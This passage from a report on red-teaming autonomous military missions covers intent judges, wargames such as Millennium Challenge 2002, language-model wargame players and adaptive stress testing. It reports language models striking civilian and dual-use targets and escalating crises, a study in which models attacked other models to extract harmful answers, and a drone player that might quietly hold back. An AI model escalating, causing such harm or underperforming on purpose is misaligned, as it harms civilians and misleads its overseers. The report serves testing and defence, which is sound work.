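This is close to the kind of failure a red team looks for, in which a system does its job but causes a harm that its task never mentioned. The drone's conditions for engaging a target concerned confidence in the identification, and the paper lists none about bystanders. Still, the benchmark caught the behaviour because its designers had already written an observable for it. They did not compare scores with the verdicts of human judges, so the results show that the benchmark can expose a foreseen fault, but not how often its scores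 would match a commander's judgment.

The other paper, *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025), keeps the commander more involved. People approve the measures before the simulation and choose among a few surviving options afterwards. In between, a program combines the measures, giving more weight to those whose variation between runs is more informative. A small numerical example rates two kinds of scenario in which a commander might use an autonomous weapon. Two purely data-driven ways of setting the weights rate the first higher. A third method, which includes an expert's prior beliefs, puts 93 percent of the weight on proportionality and rates the second higher.

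The paper also argues that casualties deserve less weight when they are high in every scenario, because they don't help to separate the options. That makes sense for ranking plans, but it would be a serious defect in an intent judge, because the commander needs to know when every available plan defeats the intent.

### In the Moment and the spread of expert opinion

DARPA's In the Moment programme assumes that there may be no right answer. Its manager, Matt Turek, says in Space War's *Developing algorithms that make decisions aligned with human experts* (2022) that ordinary AI evaluation requires people to agree on the correct output, but trusted commanders facing the same situation often disagree. He adds that fixed risk values won't work because the commander's intent changes between scenarios.

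The In the Moment programme adapts a method from medical imaging to decisions in battlefield medicine. Radiologists outline the same organ slightly differently, so researchers check whether a program's outline falls within the spread of the experts' outlines. In the Moment's researchers describe people by attributes, such as how far they favour casualties from their own unit or put their own safety first. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents a dataset in which each option is labelled as high or low on an attribute instead of right or wrong. In the system that Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes, a language model rates each option on these attributes, and the system then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to a particular person's profile.

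In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report that 64 military medical staff, when they had to choose which decision-maker to delegate to, picked the AI matched to their own profile over an unmatched one 85 percent of the time. Closer alignment correlated only weakly with higher trust, at about 0.22. British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025, but Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* gives no results.

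The trials measured whom people would trust, not whether a decision served a commander's purpose. The method could still be useful to a red team. A commander could rule on a few dozen sample cases, and a program could learn to judge from both those rulings and the paragraph stating the commander's intent.

Comparing an action with the range of expert opinion is riskier, because it would pass any action that some competent officer might take. Shattuck's company commanders were competent officers, so all 15 of the decisions that their battalion commanders rejected would fall within that range. A red team could use the range to identify the worst runs, but it needs one particular commander's view to judge the rest.

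### Language models as intent judges

No published study appears to measure how often a language model agrees with a commander about that commander's own intent. The nearest evidence concerns the law of war. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945 and asked language models to recommend actions. They used the same or other language models to score the answers, and checked these judges against human experts on 27 cases.

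Five models judged each case with and without a checklist written by specialists in military law. Using only their own legal judgement, they agreed with the experts 71.1 percent of the time on average. With the checklist, they agreed 88.9 percent of the time, and the rate at which they condemned lawful decisions fell from 20.0 to 6.2 percent.

The paper does not report how many violations the judges missed, but its percentages fit only a split of 13 lawful decisions and 14 violations. On that basis, the models missed about 37 percent of violations without the checklist and 16 percent with it. At the unaided rates, the models would find about 13 violations in the 1,000 drone runs, miss 7 and make 196 false findings. At the checklist rates, they would find about 17, miss 3 and make 60 false findings, which is fewer false findings but slightly more misses than the three-officer panel in the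 table.

These figures are rough, because one case out of 27 changes a model's agreement by almost four percentage points. They also date from early 2026, and newer models may well do better. The more lasting problem is that intent is specific to each operation, so somebody would have to write a new checklist each time. Lawyers can draw on treaties and decided cases, and one checklist for proportionality serves many missions. A checklist for intent would contain only the harms somebody had thought of, so it may improve accuracy much less when nobody considered the harm, as with the transformer.

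### Can a judge recognise what nobody wrote down?

One could object that no judge in this section, human or machine, has the commander's full intent to judge against, because no paragraph contains all of it. Shattuck makes a related point about *Auftragstaktik*, which relied on trust, shared norms and close personal knowledge of subordinates. When the US Army adopted the idea, it kept the written statement but left out most of these. A judge who has only the statement may therefore have only a small part of the intent.

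People can often recognise a violation they could never have specified in advance, so a judge does not need a definition. The commander of the twelve drones did not think of transformers, but would know at once that the mission had gone wrong on seeing the hospital lose power. A search helps because it lets people look at particular runs instead of having to imagine every possible harm. Akay and colleagues rely on the same ability when they leave the principles they cannot measure to the commander's final choice.

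The reply is convincing for the commander, though nobody can recognise a harm that the record leaves out. If the simulator has no power grid, for example, no run will show a hospital losing power. The reply is weaker for anyone or anything standing in for the commander. Li and colleagues' models became much worse at recognising violations without a written standard, and Shattuck's results suggest that officers also do considerably worse when they work from someone else's statement of intent. A practical arrangement would be for a program to screen the runs, officers to review what it flags, and the commander to decide the doubtful cases, but the commander would then never see the violations that the program missed.

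Shattuck's article describes an easy way to check a stand-in before using it. The battalion's executive officer writes three to five situation reports in which the plan no longer works but the intent still applies. The commander reasons aloud about each one on video, the subordinates do the same separately, and they all compare their reasoning. Shattuck proposed this as training, but a red team could put its panel or language model through the same exercise with a few dozen simulated runs and count the disagreements with the commander. The team would have to choose runs that include plenty of violations, because at a rate of 20 in 1,000, a random few dozen would probably contain one or none.

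## Wargames with human and language-model players

An intent judge needs mission runs to evaluate, and the oldest way to produce them is to play the mission by hand around a map. This is slow, but the players can introduce events that nobody thought to program, such as a relief agency's reaction to seeing armed drones in its flight path.

### How a staff plays a plan through

A staff wargames a course of action in short cycles of action, reaction and counteraction. One officer says what the friendly force does first. Another, usually from the intelligence section, answers as the enemy, and the first officer then says how the force responds. The staff notes the losses, the time used and any decision the commander would face, then moves on to the next critical event. Suppose the plan has a company crossing a bridge at dawn. The enemy player shells the far bank, and the company needs smoke to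 hide behind. Within ten minutes, the staff has found a fault in the plan, because the guns that can fire smoke will be on the move at that hour.

The friendly player in a wargame usually wants the plan to work. An officer moving twelve drones around a map would avoid a hospital's power lines without being told to, but the drones might not if they were acting on their own. A red team therefore gives the drones to a player who tries to defeat the commander's intent without breaking any limit. This player receives the mission envelope and the intent paragraph. The enemy player still tries to win.

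Organisers can tell the drone player to cause as much harm as the limits allow. This shows how bad things could get within those limits, but some of what the player finds will be far-fetched because the real drones aren't malicious. Alternatively, organisers can give the player the drones' actual scoring rule and ask for as many points as possible, with no regard for anything the rule leaves out. This is closer to what an optimiser does, so harm that arises this way deserves more worry than harm the player worked deliberately to cause.

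### A session with the twelve drones

The session uses the envelope and intent of the worked example and is equally invented. It has twelve turns of half an hour each, which fill the six-hour limit, and five people take part:

- The drone player has the envelope and the drones' scoring rule, which rewards destroyed radars and launchers.
- The enemy player has radars, launchers and decoys, and wants to stop the relief flights.
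- The town player speaks for everyone else on the map, including the hospital, the power company and the relief agency's pilots.
- The umpire logs each move, checks it against the limits and rules on its outcome.
- The commander wrote the intent and stays out of the room until the end, since the drone player could otherwise read the answer off the commander's face.

In the first turn the drones spread out over the box. The enemy player switches on a radar directly beneath the air corridor for a minute. Four drones fly over to circle above the spot, because a radar detected once is their best chance of points. In the second turn the enemy player does the same 8 km further along the corridor and draws four more drones. The town player asks whether a relief pilot would fly into airspace with eight armed drones in it. Nobody at the table knows, so the umpire rules that the agency would keep its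 aircraft on the ground. For the remaining ten turns the enemy player briefly switches on a radar whenever the drones seem about to leave, and no relief flights use the corridor.

The drones have not fired or left their assigned area, and the umpire has logged no breach of any limit. The log looks much like the one from the good run, in which the drones circle all day and frightened crews keep their radars off. The commander returns, hears that no relief flight arrived, and says the run violated the intent.

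To close the gap, the commander adds a limit of two drones in the corridor at any time, and the team replays from the second turn. The enemy player responds by moving every launcher under the corridor, where two drones can't deal with them. A third version keeps all the drones out of the corridor for twenty minutes in every hour, when the relief agency flies. This version works for the rest of the afternoon. The standby rule that helped to bring down the F/A-18 in 2003 also looked like a sensible fix, so the team should replay a run that went well under the old limits before adopting this one.

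A session like this proves that the limits allow a harm, and the move-by-move record lets anyone argue about whether that harm is plausible. In this case, the answer depends on the umpire's guess about the relief agency, which a phone call could settle. The record doesn't show how likely the harm is, because one enemy player thought of the radar trick on one afternoon, and nobody knows how many real crews would. A session that turned up no harm would not have shown that the envelope was sound either, since it might only have meant that none of the five people had the idea.

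### Millennium Challenge 2002

A red player's findings are useful only if the organisers let them stand. The best-known American wargame is famous mainly for a dispute over whether its organisers let the red player's findings stand.

Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that then tested new ways of fighting for all the US services, ran Millennium Challenge in July and August 2002 with more than 13,500 people and both live and simulated forces. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the aim was to assess whether a joint task force could carry out "Rapid Decisive Operations", a new concept for fighting wars. Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officials for *Millennium Challenge*, puts the cost at $250 million. The American side, Blue, had 350 players under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, and the opposing side, Red, had 90 under Paul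 Van Riper, a retired Marine general who played a rogue commander in the Gulf. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had chosen Van Riper for being devious and announced beforehand that Red could win.

Van Riper gave his own account of the exercise in a classified memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). A researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it in 2013, and the Pentagon declassified part of it eleven years later.

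In the game, Blue gave Red an ultimatum with a deadline. Van Riper, who had tried twice to open talks, assumed Blue would attack when the deadline expired. Red rehearsed an air strike over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it meant to use, and saw no reaction from Blue. Because Blue could intercept radio and telephone traffic, Red sent its most sensitive orders by courier, and its control towers signalled to aircraft with lights. Its officers needed few messages because they had mission-type orders and had known each other for a long time. Red then struck first, with missiles fired from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, in ten minutes at most. Kernan later told Van Riper that he was playing out of character, which is not the same as breaking the rules.

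The control group that umpired the exercise ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. By Van Riper's account, it had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships that Blue needed in order to continue. The control group also put further limits on Red:

- At night Red could not start a fight. The organisers rewrote this rule twice in two days, and the last version let Blue attack on land while Red could only defend itself.
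- From 29 July the exercise director sent orders for the Red force to Van Riper's chief of staff, over Van Riper's head.
- Controllers had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to turn off one battery that lay near the route of a parachute drop.
- They refused Red's requests to use chemical weapons.
- On 5 August, when Blue could not muster enough force to take four islands, they told Red to script a surrender on two of them.

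Van Riper thought that after 29 July Blue no longer faced an enemy who could win, and that the results should be interpreted with that in mind.

Kernan answered at a Pentagon briefing, recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He called Millennium Challenge an experiment in new concepts, with an opposing force that thinks freely within constraints. Real troops were waiting, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so there was no time to let a chemical attack clear. He also argued that the sinking was partly an artefact of how the exercise was run. Live ships had to stay in peacetime training lanes close to shore, and the simulation moved their computer counterparts there, where no navy would have put them in wartime. The controllers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence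 systems because they had been attacking civilian traffic.

Kernan has a point about the fleet, but removing the artefacts would not erase all the losses. The organisers later found that the linked simulations had also kept Blue's ships from shooting down air-launched missiles. When Van Riper's expert, a retired officer with 30 years in surface warfare, discounted every hit by an air-launched missile, only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, came off the list of losses. His recount did not correct for the position of the ships or their missing defences against other missiles, so it is unclear how many would have sunk in a fairer game.

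Officials probably erred less in refloating the fleet than in later presenting a scripted victory as a success for the concepts. After the refloating, Bell's staff used the lessons of the first attack to fend off later ones, which is what a red team hopes for, and Bell told Zenko that Van Riper had done exactly what he was supposed to. The command's final report, which Zenko quotes, concedes that it constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted". The same report, according to The Spokesman-Review, described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Kernan was more careful at his briefing and said that two of the four main concepts were not ready. *Six Rules for Wargaming*, written for War on the Rocks by a member of the Red team and a co-author, says that teachers of the subject have used the exercise for over a decade as an example of how not to run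 a wargame.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2002), Japanese planners wargamed the Battle of Midway in advance. Several of their carriers sank in the game, but the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors.

The practical lesson for a mission red team is to record the first result before anyone resets the game, and to keep the search for actions that defeat the commander's intent separate from any exercise with a timetable. Accepting a defeat is very expensive in an exercise with 13,500 people and borrowed aircraft, so the search is better suited to a small group, such as five people at a table.

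Red's attack on the fleet was an enemy action, so we can learn little from it about harmful actions that obey the rules. Blue, however, caused unplanned harm on the night of 30 July, when it acted to get transport aircraft past SA-20 air-defence missiles. Censors have removed the details from the memo, but Van Riper writes that civilians died when a second-order effect cut off their medical care, and that earlier attacks had apparently already destroyed the missiles. He lists this as an undesirable effect and does not call it a breach of Blue's rules. The incident closely resembles the hospital case in the drone example, although the organisers were scripting much of the play by then.

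Another case shows how an umpire can erase such a finding. Kernan told reporters that a Blue strike on a store of chemical or biological weapons would have caused "horrific" unintended harm to civilians, because the person who chose the munition did not know everything inside. Van Riper describes a strike on 5 August, possibly the same one, and says the control group ruled that the munitions had worked perfectly and that nobody had been hurt.

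### When the pieces are machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, reports on a wargame about how autonomous systems change a crisis between states. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used that choice to signal resolve. The systems' speed then led to escalation that nobody had intended.

When a player chooses a setting to send a message, that setting also determines when the machine fires, much as the order to ready the launchers did in the F/A-18 case. RAND attributes the escalation in its game to speed and mentions no malfunction, which suggests that the systems behaved as their players had set them. If so, each shot could have respected its limits on area, target and weapons while the exchange as a whole led to an outcome no player wanted.

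RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. In the drone mission, the enemy's crews might switch off their radars and drive the launchers away to show that they will let the relief flights pass. The drones would still recognise and destroy the launchers, which none of the five limits forbids, and the crews' commander might well close the corridor in reply.

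But in a game played by hand, somebody has to decide what the machine does. In another RAND experiment, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include fully autonomous combat vehicles. The rule book determines how the vehicles in such a game behave. Players can discover harmful consequences of those rules, but they can't discover quirks in the vehicles' software because the game doesn't run any. If the rule book is wrong about the machine, the finding may be wrong as well. The drone player who circled over the corridor may also have been wrong about what the machine would do. This can be checked by putting the real policy in the same situation in a simulator and seeing whether it circles too.

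### How the brief shapes what testers find

Whoever writes the players' instructions must decide whether to list the harms that the commander fears most. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such choices matter. Its testers were language models trying to get harmful answers out of other language models, so its numbers don't apply to wargames, but wargame designers face the same problem of what to include in the instructions.

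They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, such as length and whether they defined harm. They then took five real sets of instructions and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For example, the vaguest version for physical harm named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most precise asked for steps to make the poison ricin. One attacking model produced 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another model judged the 20,812 usable answers.

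| Feature of the brief | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named vaguely | 18.3% |
| Harm named at the middle level | 16.1% |
| Harm named precisely | 17.3% |
| Worked examples included | 21.7% |
| No worked examples | 14.4% |
| Harm defined | 15.1% |
| Harm not defined | 18.7% |
| Short brief | 18.0% |
| Medium-length brief | 14.9% |
| Long brief | 19.2% |

Changing the kind of harm named in the brief had a modest effect on the odds of success, nearly as large as that of changing the model under attack. The odds typically moved by a factor of about 1.24 for the kind of harm and 1.31 for the model.

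The evidence for some rows is weaker than for others. None of the five original sets of instructions was tested both with and without worked examples, so the apparent effect of examples could come from other differences between the sets. Against one well-guarded target, 13.9 percent of attacks succeeded under the vaguest brief for physical harm but only 5.3 percent when the brief named ricin, probably because the target had learned to refuse such requests. A drone mission has no learned refusals, so this difference may not apply to it.

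For a mission, the most important finding by Feffer and colleagues is that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms its players were never told to look for. If the drone player's brief had listed blast casualties, damage to the hospital and loss of drones, the player would have had little reason to try blocking the corridor by circling in it. Giving players examples of harms may lead to more successful attacks, but the study counted successful attacks rather than different kinds of harm, so a higher count could reflect the same discovery repeated. It would be sensible to give players only the envelope and the intent paragraph in the first session, and the list of feared harms in a second. The brief should be printed beside the results, since "we found nothing" means little to a commander who can't see what the players were looking for.

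### Language models as players

Human players are slow and expensive, while a language model can play continuously. Thunderforge, a US programme that Drinkall describes, aims to use models both to draft operation plans and to wargame them automatically. In most published experiments, models play whole countries, and several of these experiments are based on a 2024 game by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models escalated.

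In Drinkall's version, six fictional nations, all run by the same model, went through a 14-turn air crisis. On each turn, a nation picked three actions from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on purely civilian ones such as refugee camps and hospitals, and five on "dual-use" sites such as ports and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall ran the game thirty times with each of three models.

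An attack on a refugee camp is unlawful, and any sensible envelope forbids it. An attack on a power station may be lawful if the station makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and its loss offers a definite advantage. Compliant-but-harmful actions are therefore much more likely among the dual-use strikes. The table compares Drinkall's results with what a player choosing at random would do. Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, and a sixth of the list is civilian targets.

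| Player | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | two-thirds | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | one-third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | one-sixth | 0.9 | 14.8 |
| Random choice | practically all | 42 | 42 |

All three models chose civilian targets in some runs, breaking the most basic rule of targeting, though they did so between 12 and 47 times less often than chance. For dual-use targets, the reduction was less than threefold. LLaMA-3.1 made nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini-2.5, but Drinkall found no significant difference between the models in strikes on dual-use targets. A buyer who picked the model with the fewest unlawful strikes would therefore have no good evidence that it would also make fewer harmful strikes that the law allows.

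The game still falls well short of testing for harmful actions that comply with every limit. The nations had no mission envelope and no commander whose intent they could defeat. Each kind of strike carried a fixed casualty estimate, so a hit on a power station counted as ten casualties whether it was the first or the third, even if it cut off the hospital's last power supply. But the average estimate per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a red team that ends its games early to save money could miss the worst strikes.

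Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, took up Rivera and colleagues' game to see how easily they could calm the players down. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, to run eight nations for 14 days, with ten runs for each condition. Every action had a score, from −2 for a peace move to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average was 6.37 with the standard prompt at a temperature of 1. (Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.)

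Lowering the temperature to 0.01 cut the average score by 48 percent. Adding an instruction to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57 percent, and nuclear actions disappeared. These had been rare to begin with, at 0.08 per nation in each run, or about six across all ten runs. Adding a fifty-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent.

Elbaum and Panter find this reassuring and conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result does show that a careless prompt can make a model look more dangerous than it needs to be. However, the game did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their objectives, and a nation that does nothing would also score well. For a red team, the more useful implication is that the rates depend on the settings. If fifty words can halve the harm, then "two-thirds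 of runs" describes LLaMA-3.1 with a particular prompt and a list of actions, half of which were strikes. Drinkall makes a similar point about that list. Running a thousand games instead of thirty would make the figure more precise but no more applicable to a real mission.

A red team can also raise the temperature and remove the reminder to de-escalate, which should produce more varied play and more harm to examine. At a temperature near zero, ten runs will be much alike, which suits an adviser that needs to be predictable but not a search for harmful actions.

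The models in both studies are now several generations old, and newer ones may behave quite differently. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know. We Should Find Out*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed states in a crisis over a long-standing border dispute. They conclude that the cause of AI escalation is unknown and should be investigated.

Neither Drinkall nor Elbaum and Panter had officers play the same game, so their results can't show whether people would have hit fewer power stations. A model that picks from 30 actions can't add one of its own, as Van Riper did when he used couriers and signal lamps. A red team could let the model write its orders freely, as a human player does, but an umpire would then have to work out what each order would lead to, and every run would add more guesses like the one about the relief agency.

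A model may also refuse to play its role. Feffer and colleagues had to switch off their attacking model's step-by-step reasoning because the model refused to write attacks with it on. A drone player that quietly holds back would be harder to spot than one that refuses outright, though the log would show a clean run in either case. One way to catch this is to include a mission with a known gap, such as the three strikes on the hospital's supplies, and see whether the model exploits it.

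## Automated search for conditions that make a fixed system do harm

In a wargame played by hand, somebody has to guess what the drones would do. A simulator can run their real software thousands of times while a search program changes conditions such as the weather, sensor errors, enemy moves and civilian traffic. The software stays fixed, so the search tests the system that the commander is about to launch.

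The simplest method is to draw conditions at random and wait for something to go wrong. This works poorly for a system that rarely fails, because almost every run is uneventful. Adaptive stress testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose the conditions for later ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full and applies it to software that keeps aircraft from colliding.

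### Looking for the most likely failure

Almost any system fails if conditions are bad enough. An oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no software could prevent that crash. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure:

maximise ∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to s_end ∈ E.

Here sₜ is the state of the simulated world at step t, and xₜ is the disturbance at that step, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. A model of the environment gives each disturbance a probability p(xₜ | sₜ). E is the set of failure states, and the run must end in one of them.

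Lee and colleagues recast this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. An agent sees a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. In this case, the agent is the tester and its actions are the disturbances. The system under test is just part of the world that the agent acts on. The reward has three parts:

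- At every step before the end, the agent receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), which is lower for less likely disturbances.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it loses d, the "miss distance", which measures how close the run came to failing.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one gets the highest reward. The bonus has to be large enough that even an unlikely failure scores higher than a likely success. The miss distance gives the agent something to learn from before it has found any failure. Without a miss distance, the method still works, but usually more slowly.

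The simulator needs only three functions. Initialize resets it to the starting state. Step moves it forward and returns the probability of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. IsTerminal returns whether the run is over. The tester doesn't need the system's source code, which is useful when a contractor keeps it secret. It doesn't need to see the simulator's state either, because it can pass in seeds, numbers that fix the simulator's random draws. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same run.

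### Two solvers

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of seed sequences. At each branching point it picks the seed x with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s, x) ).

Q is the average total reward that followed this choice in earlier runs, N(s) counts visits to the branching point, and N(s, x) counts how often the search has tried this seed there. The first term favours choices that have worked, the second favours choices that have rarely been tried, and the constant c sets the balance between them. When the search reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point, finishes the run with random seeds, and then updates Q along the path. There are so many possible seeds that the search could try a new one every time and learn nothing, so a further rule limits how quickly new branches are added.

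The other solver uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which disturbances to choose. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next and takes the previous disturbance and the starting conditions as inputs. In its example, a pedestrian crosses the road in front of a driverless car that starts between about 26 and 44 metres away. A single trained network covers that whole range, whereas tree search must be rerun for each starting position. This would help with the drone mission, where nobody knows beforehand where the launchers will be.

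### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It was due to replace an older system, TCAS. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Search | Starting situations | Situations with a failure found |
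|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails but TCAS does not | 2,700 | 10 |
| TCAS fails but ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 22 |

In a separate comparison with two aircraft, random sampling found no failures in the same computing time. The figures in the table are not failure rates, because the search was designed to cause failures and started from situations likely to lead to them. Most of the two-aircraft failures required an unlucky combination of events, such as the aircraft crossing in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond. When a search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

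The most useful finding came from runs with three aircraft. In some of them, ACAS X gave all three the same climb rate to follow, so they drew closer without separating in height. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases each one receives conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. As with the three strikes on the hospital's supplies, a rule that works for each part separately fails when the parts are combined.

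The last two rows come from differential adaptive stress testing. It runs a simulator for each of two systems, using the same seeds, and rewards the agent when the first system fails and the second does not. A red team could use it after every change to a policy or a limit to look for situations that the change has made worse.

### Changing what counts as a failure

A near-collision is easy to define. For a military mission, the failure event has to become "no limit broken, intent defeated". With A as the set of trajectories that break no limit, the new event is

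E* = { τ ∈ A : J(τ) = 1 },

where J(τ) = 1 means that the intent judge finds a violation of the commander's intent. A run that breaks a limit stops at once and earns a penalty larger than any miss distance. The team discards it from this search and reports it to the engineers as an ordinary breach.

This event depends on the whole run, while the original method uses only the final state. The simulator therefore has to log missiles fired, damage done and flights delayed throughout the run, and the judge reads the log at the end. The original reward is also the same for every failure, so an hour without power at the hospital would count as much as a week.

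Lee and colleagues used 2,000 runs for each two-aircraft encounter. At that rate, 100 starting positions would need 200,000 verdicts, so the judge has to be a program. The search will also exploit the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged 6 percent of ordinary missions, roughly the rate for lawful decisions in *WARBENCH* with a checklist, the search would produce a higher share of false findings than random sampling, because it selects for likely runs and ordinary runs are the likeliest. It would probably settle on a harmless run that the judge had wrongly flagged. An officer therefore has to check each trajectory the search returns, and whenever a finding is false, the team has to correct the judge and search again.

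Enemy moves are hard to assign probabilities to. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. Weather records can supply probabilities for wind, but no such records exist for where an enemy crew will park a launcher. An enemy who understands the drones may also deliberately choose the worst place. One solution is to let the search make any physically possible enemy move without penalty, penalizing it only for unlikely weather, sensor errors and civilian events.

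### A search on the twelve-drone mission

Suppose the simulator includes the town's power lines and fuel depot, and divides the six hours into 36 ten-minute steps. The miss distance is how many of the hospital's three supplies still work at the end. The search is limited to 2,000 runs and starts with a guessed probability for each parking place. All the figures are invented.

| Run | What happens | Supplies left |
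|---|---|---|
| 1 | Launchers park in open fields | 3 |
| 60 | A launcher parks by the northern transformer (1 in 20), and a strike destroys both | 2 |
| 210 | A gust carries a drone out of the box | Run discarded |
| 400 | Launchers also park under the southern line (1 in 20) and by the fuel depot (1 in 50), and the drones strike them | 0 |
| 1,300 | The power company shuts the southern line for repairs (1 in 10), so strikes at the transformer and depot are enough | 0 |

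Run 60 scores higher than run 1, so the search returns to run 60's opening moves and tries different continuations. Run 400 is the first run the judge flags, and its three parking choices have a combined probability of 1 in 20,000. The search then looks for more likely failures and finds one in run 1,300, where the unusual events have a combined probability of about 1 in 10,000. Two thousand random runs would have had about a one-in-four chance of including either kind of failure.

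If the enemy's moves cost nothing, the order changes. Run 400 then needs no luck at all, while run 1,300 still needs the repairs.

The miss distance also steers the search toward the hospital. A run in which the drones waste their missiles on decoys leaves all three supplies working, so the miss distance does not steer the search toward similar runs. To find such runs, the team would need another search whose miss distance is the time the corridor stays open.

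### Unavoidable failures and repeats

Adaptive stress testing tends to return failures that the system could not have avoided, and to return the same kind repeatedly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports both problems in a simulation of two cars approaching two pedestrians at a crosswalk. In all 25 failures that the search returned, a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped.

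They tried two changes to the reward. One gave a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found. The search then returned 15 failures caused by pedestrians, 4 in which the first car braked too little, and 6 in which the second car followed too closely. The other, tested with one car and one pedestrian, counted a collision only if the car had broken a published set of driving rules for more than a chosen share of the run. In most of the collisions found this way, the car had broken the rules for over a quarter of the time.

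The bonus for variety would work unchanged for the drone mission. The test for blame would not, because it relies on broken rules and the drone search discards every run that breaks one. A differential search could test for blame instead, with one simulator running the drones normally and the other making them hold their fire. If an enemy shell cuts the hospital's power in both, the drones are not to blame. This comparison doesn't work for the air corridor, which may stay closed if the drones hold their fire, so there the second simulator would need to run a sensible alternative plan.

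*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) warns that testing only the hardest tasks may miss failures, and recommends spreading tests evenly when nobody knows where the failures are. A red team could reserve part of its computing time for evenly spread tests instead of searching only where failure seems likely.

### Slow simulators

Detailed simulators are slow, and a search needs many runs. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) therefore searches a crude, fast simulator first, then uses the "backward algorithm" to carry the failures it finds over to a detailed one. The algorithm starts in the detailed simulator a few steps before the crash, where a failure is easy to reach. Once it finds one, it moves the starting point earlier and trains again, until it reaches the beginning of the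 run. If it moves back five times in a row without finding a failure, it rejects the original failure as a product of the crude simulator.

In the most demanding comparison, the detailed simulator modelled a car's laser-based perception. A direct search took 135,000 detailed steps to find a failure. The backward algorithm took 6,330, after 100,000 steps in the less detailed simulator. In Nvidia's industrial simulator DriveSim, the backward algorithm found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that pace, 135,000 steps would take about two weeks, and few commanders could wait that long.

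Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some failures in the detailed simulator may have no counterpart in the crude one. If the crude simulator left out the power grid, searching it could never turn up the hospital failure as a starting point.

### Naval vehicles at Johns Hopkins

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool for a different kind of search. It maps an autonomous vehicle's "performance boundaries", where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) explains that test ranges can run very few live trials and need help choosing them.

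In their example, a simulated underwater vehicle must reach a goal and return to a recovery point before its battery runs out. The search moves three obstacles around a 2 km area. After each batch of runs, it fits a statistical model to the scores and places the next runs where the scores seem to change sharply or where it has little data. On artificial problems with known boundaries, the search covered nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half the runs that evenly spread sampling needed.

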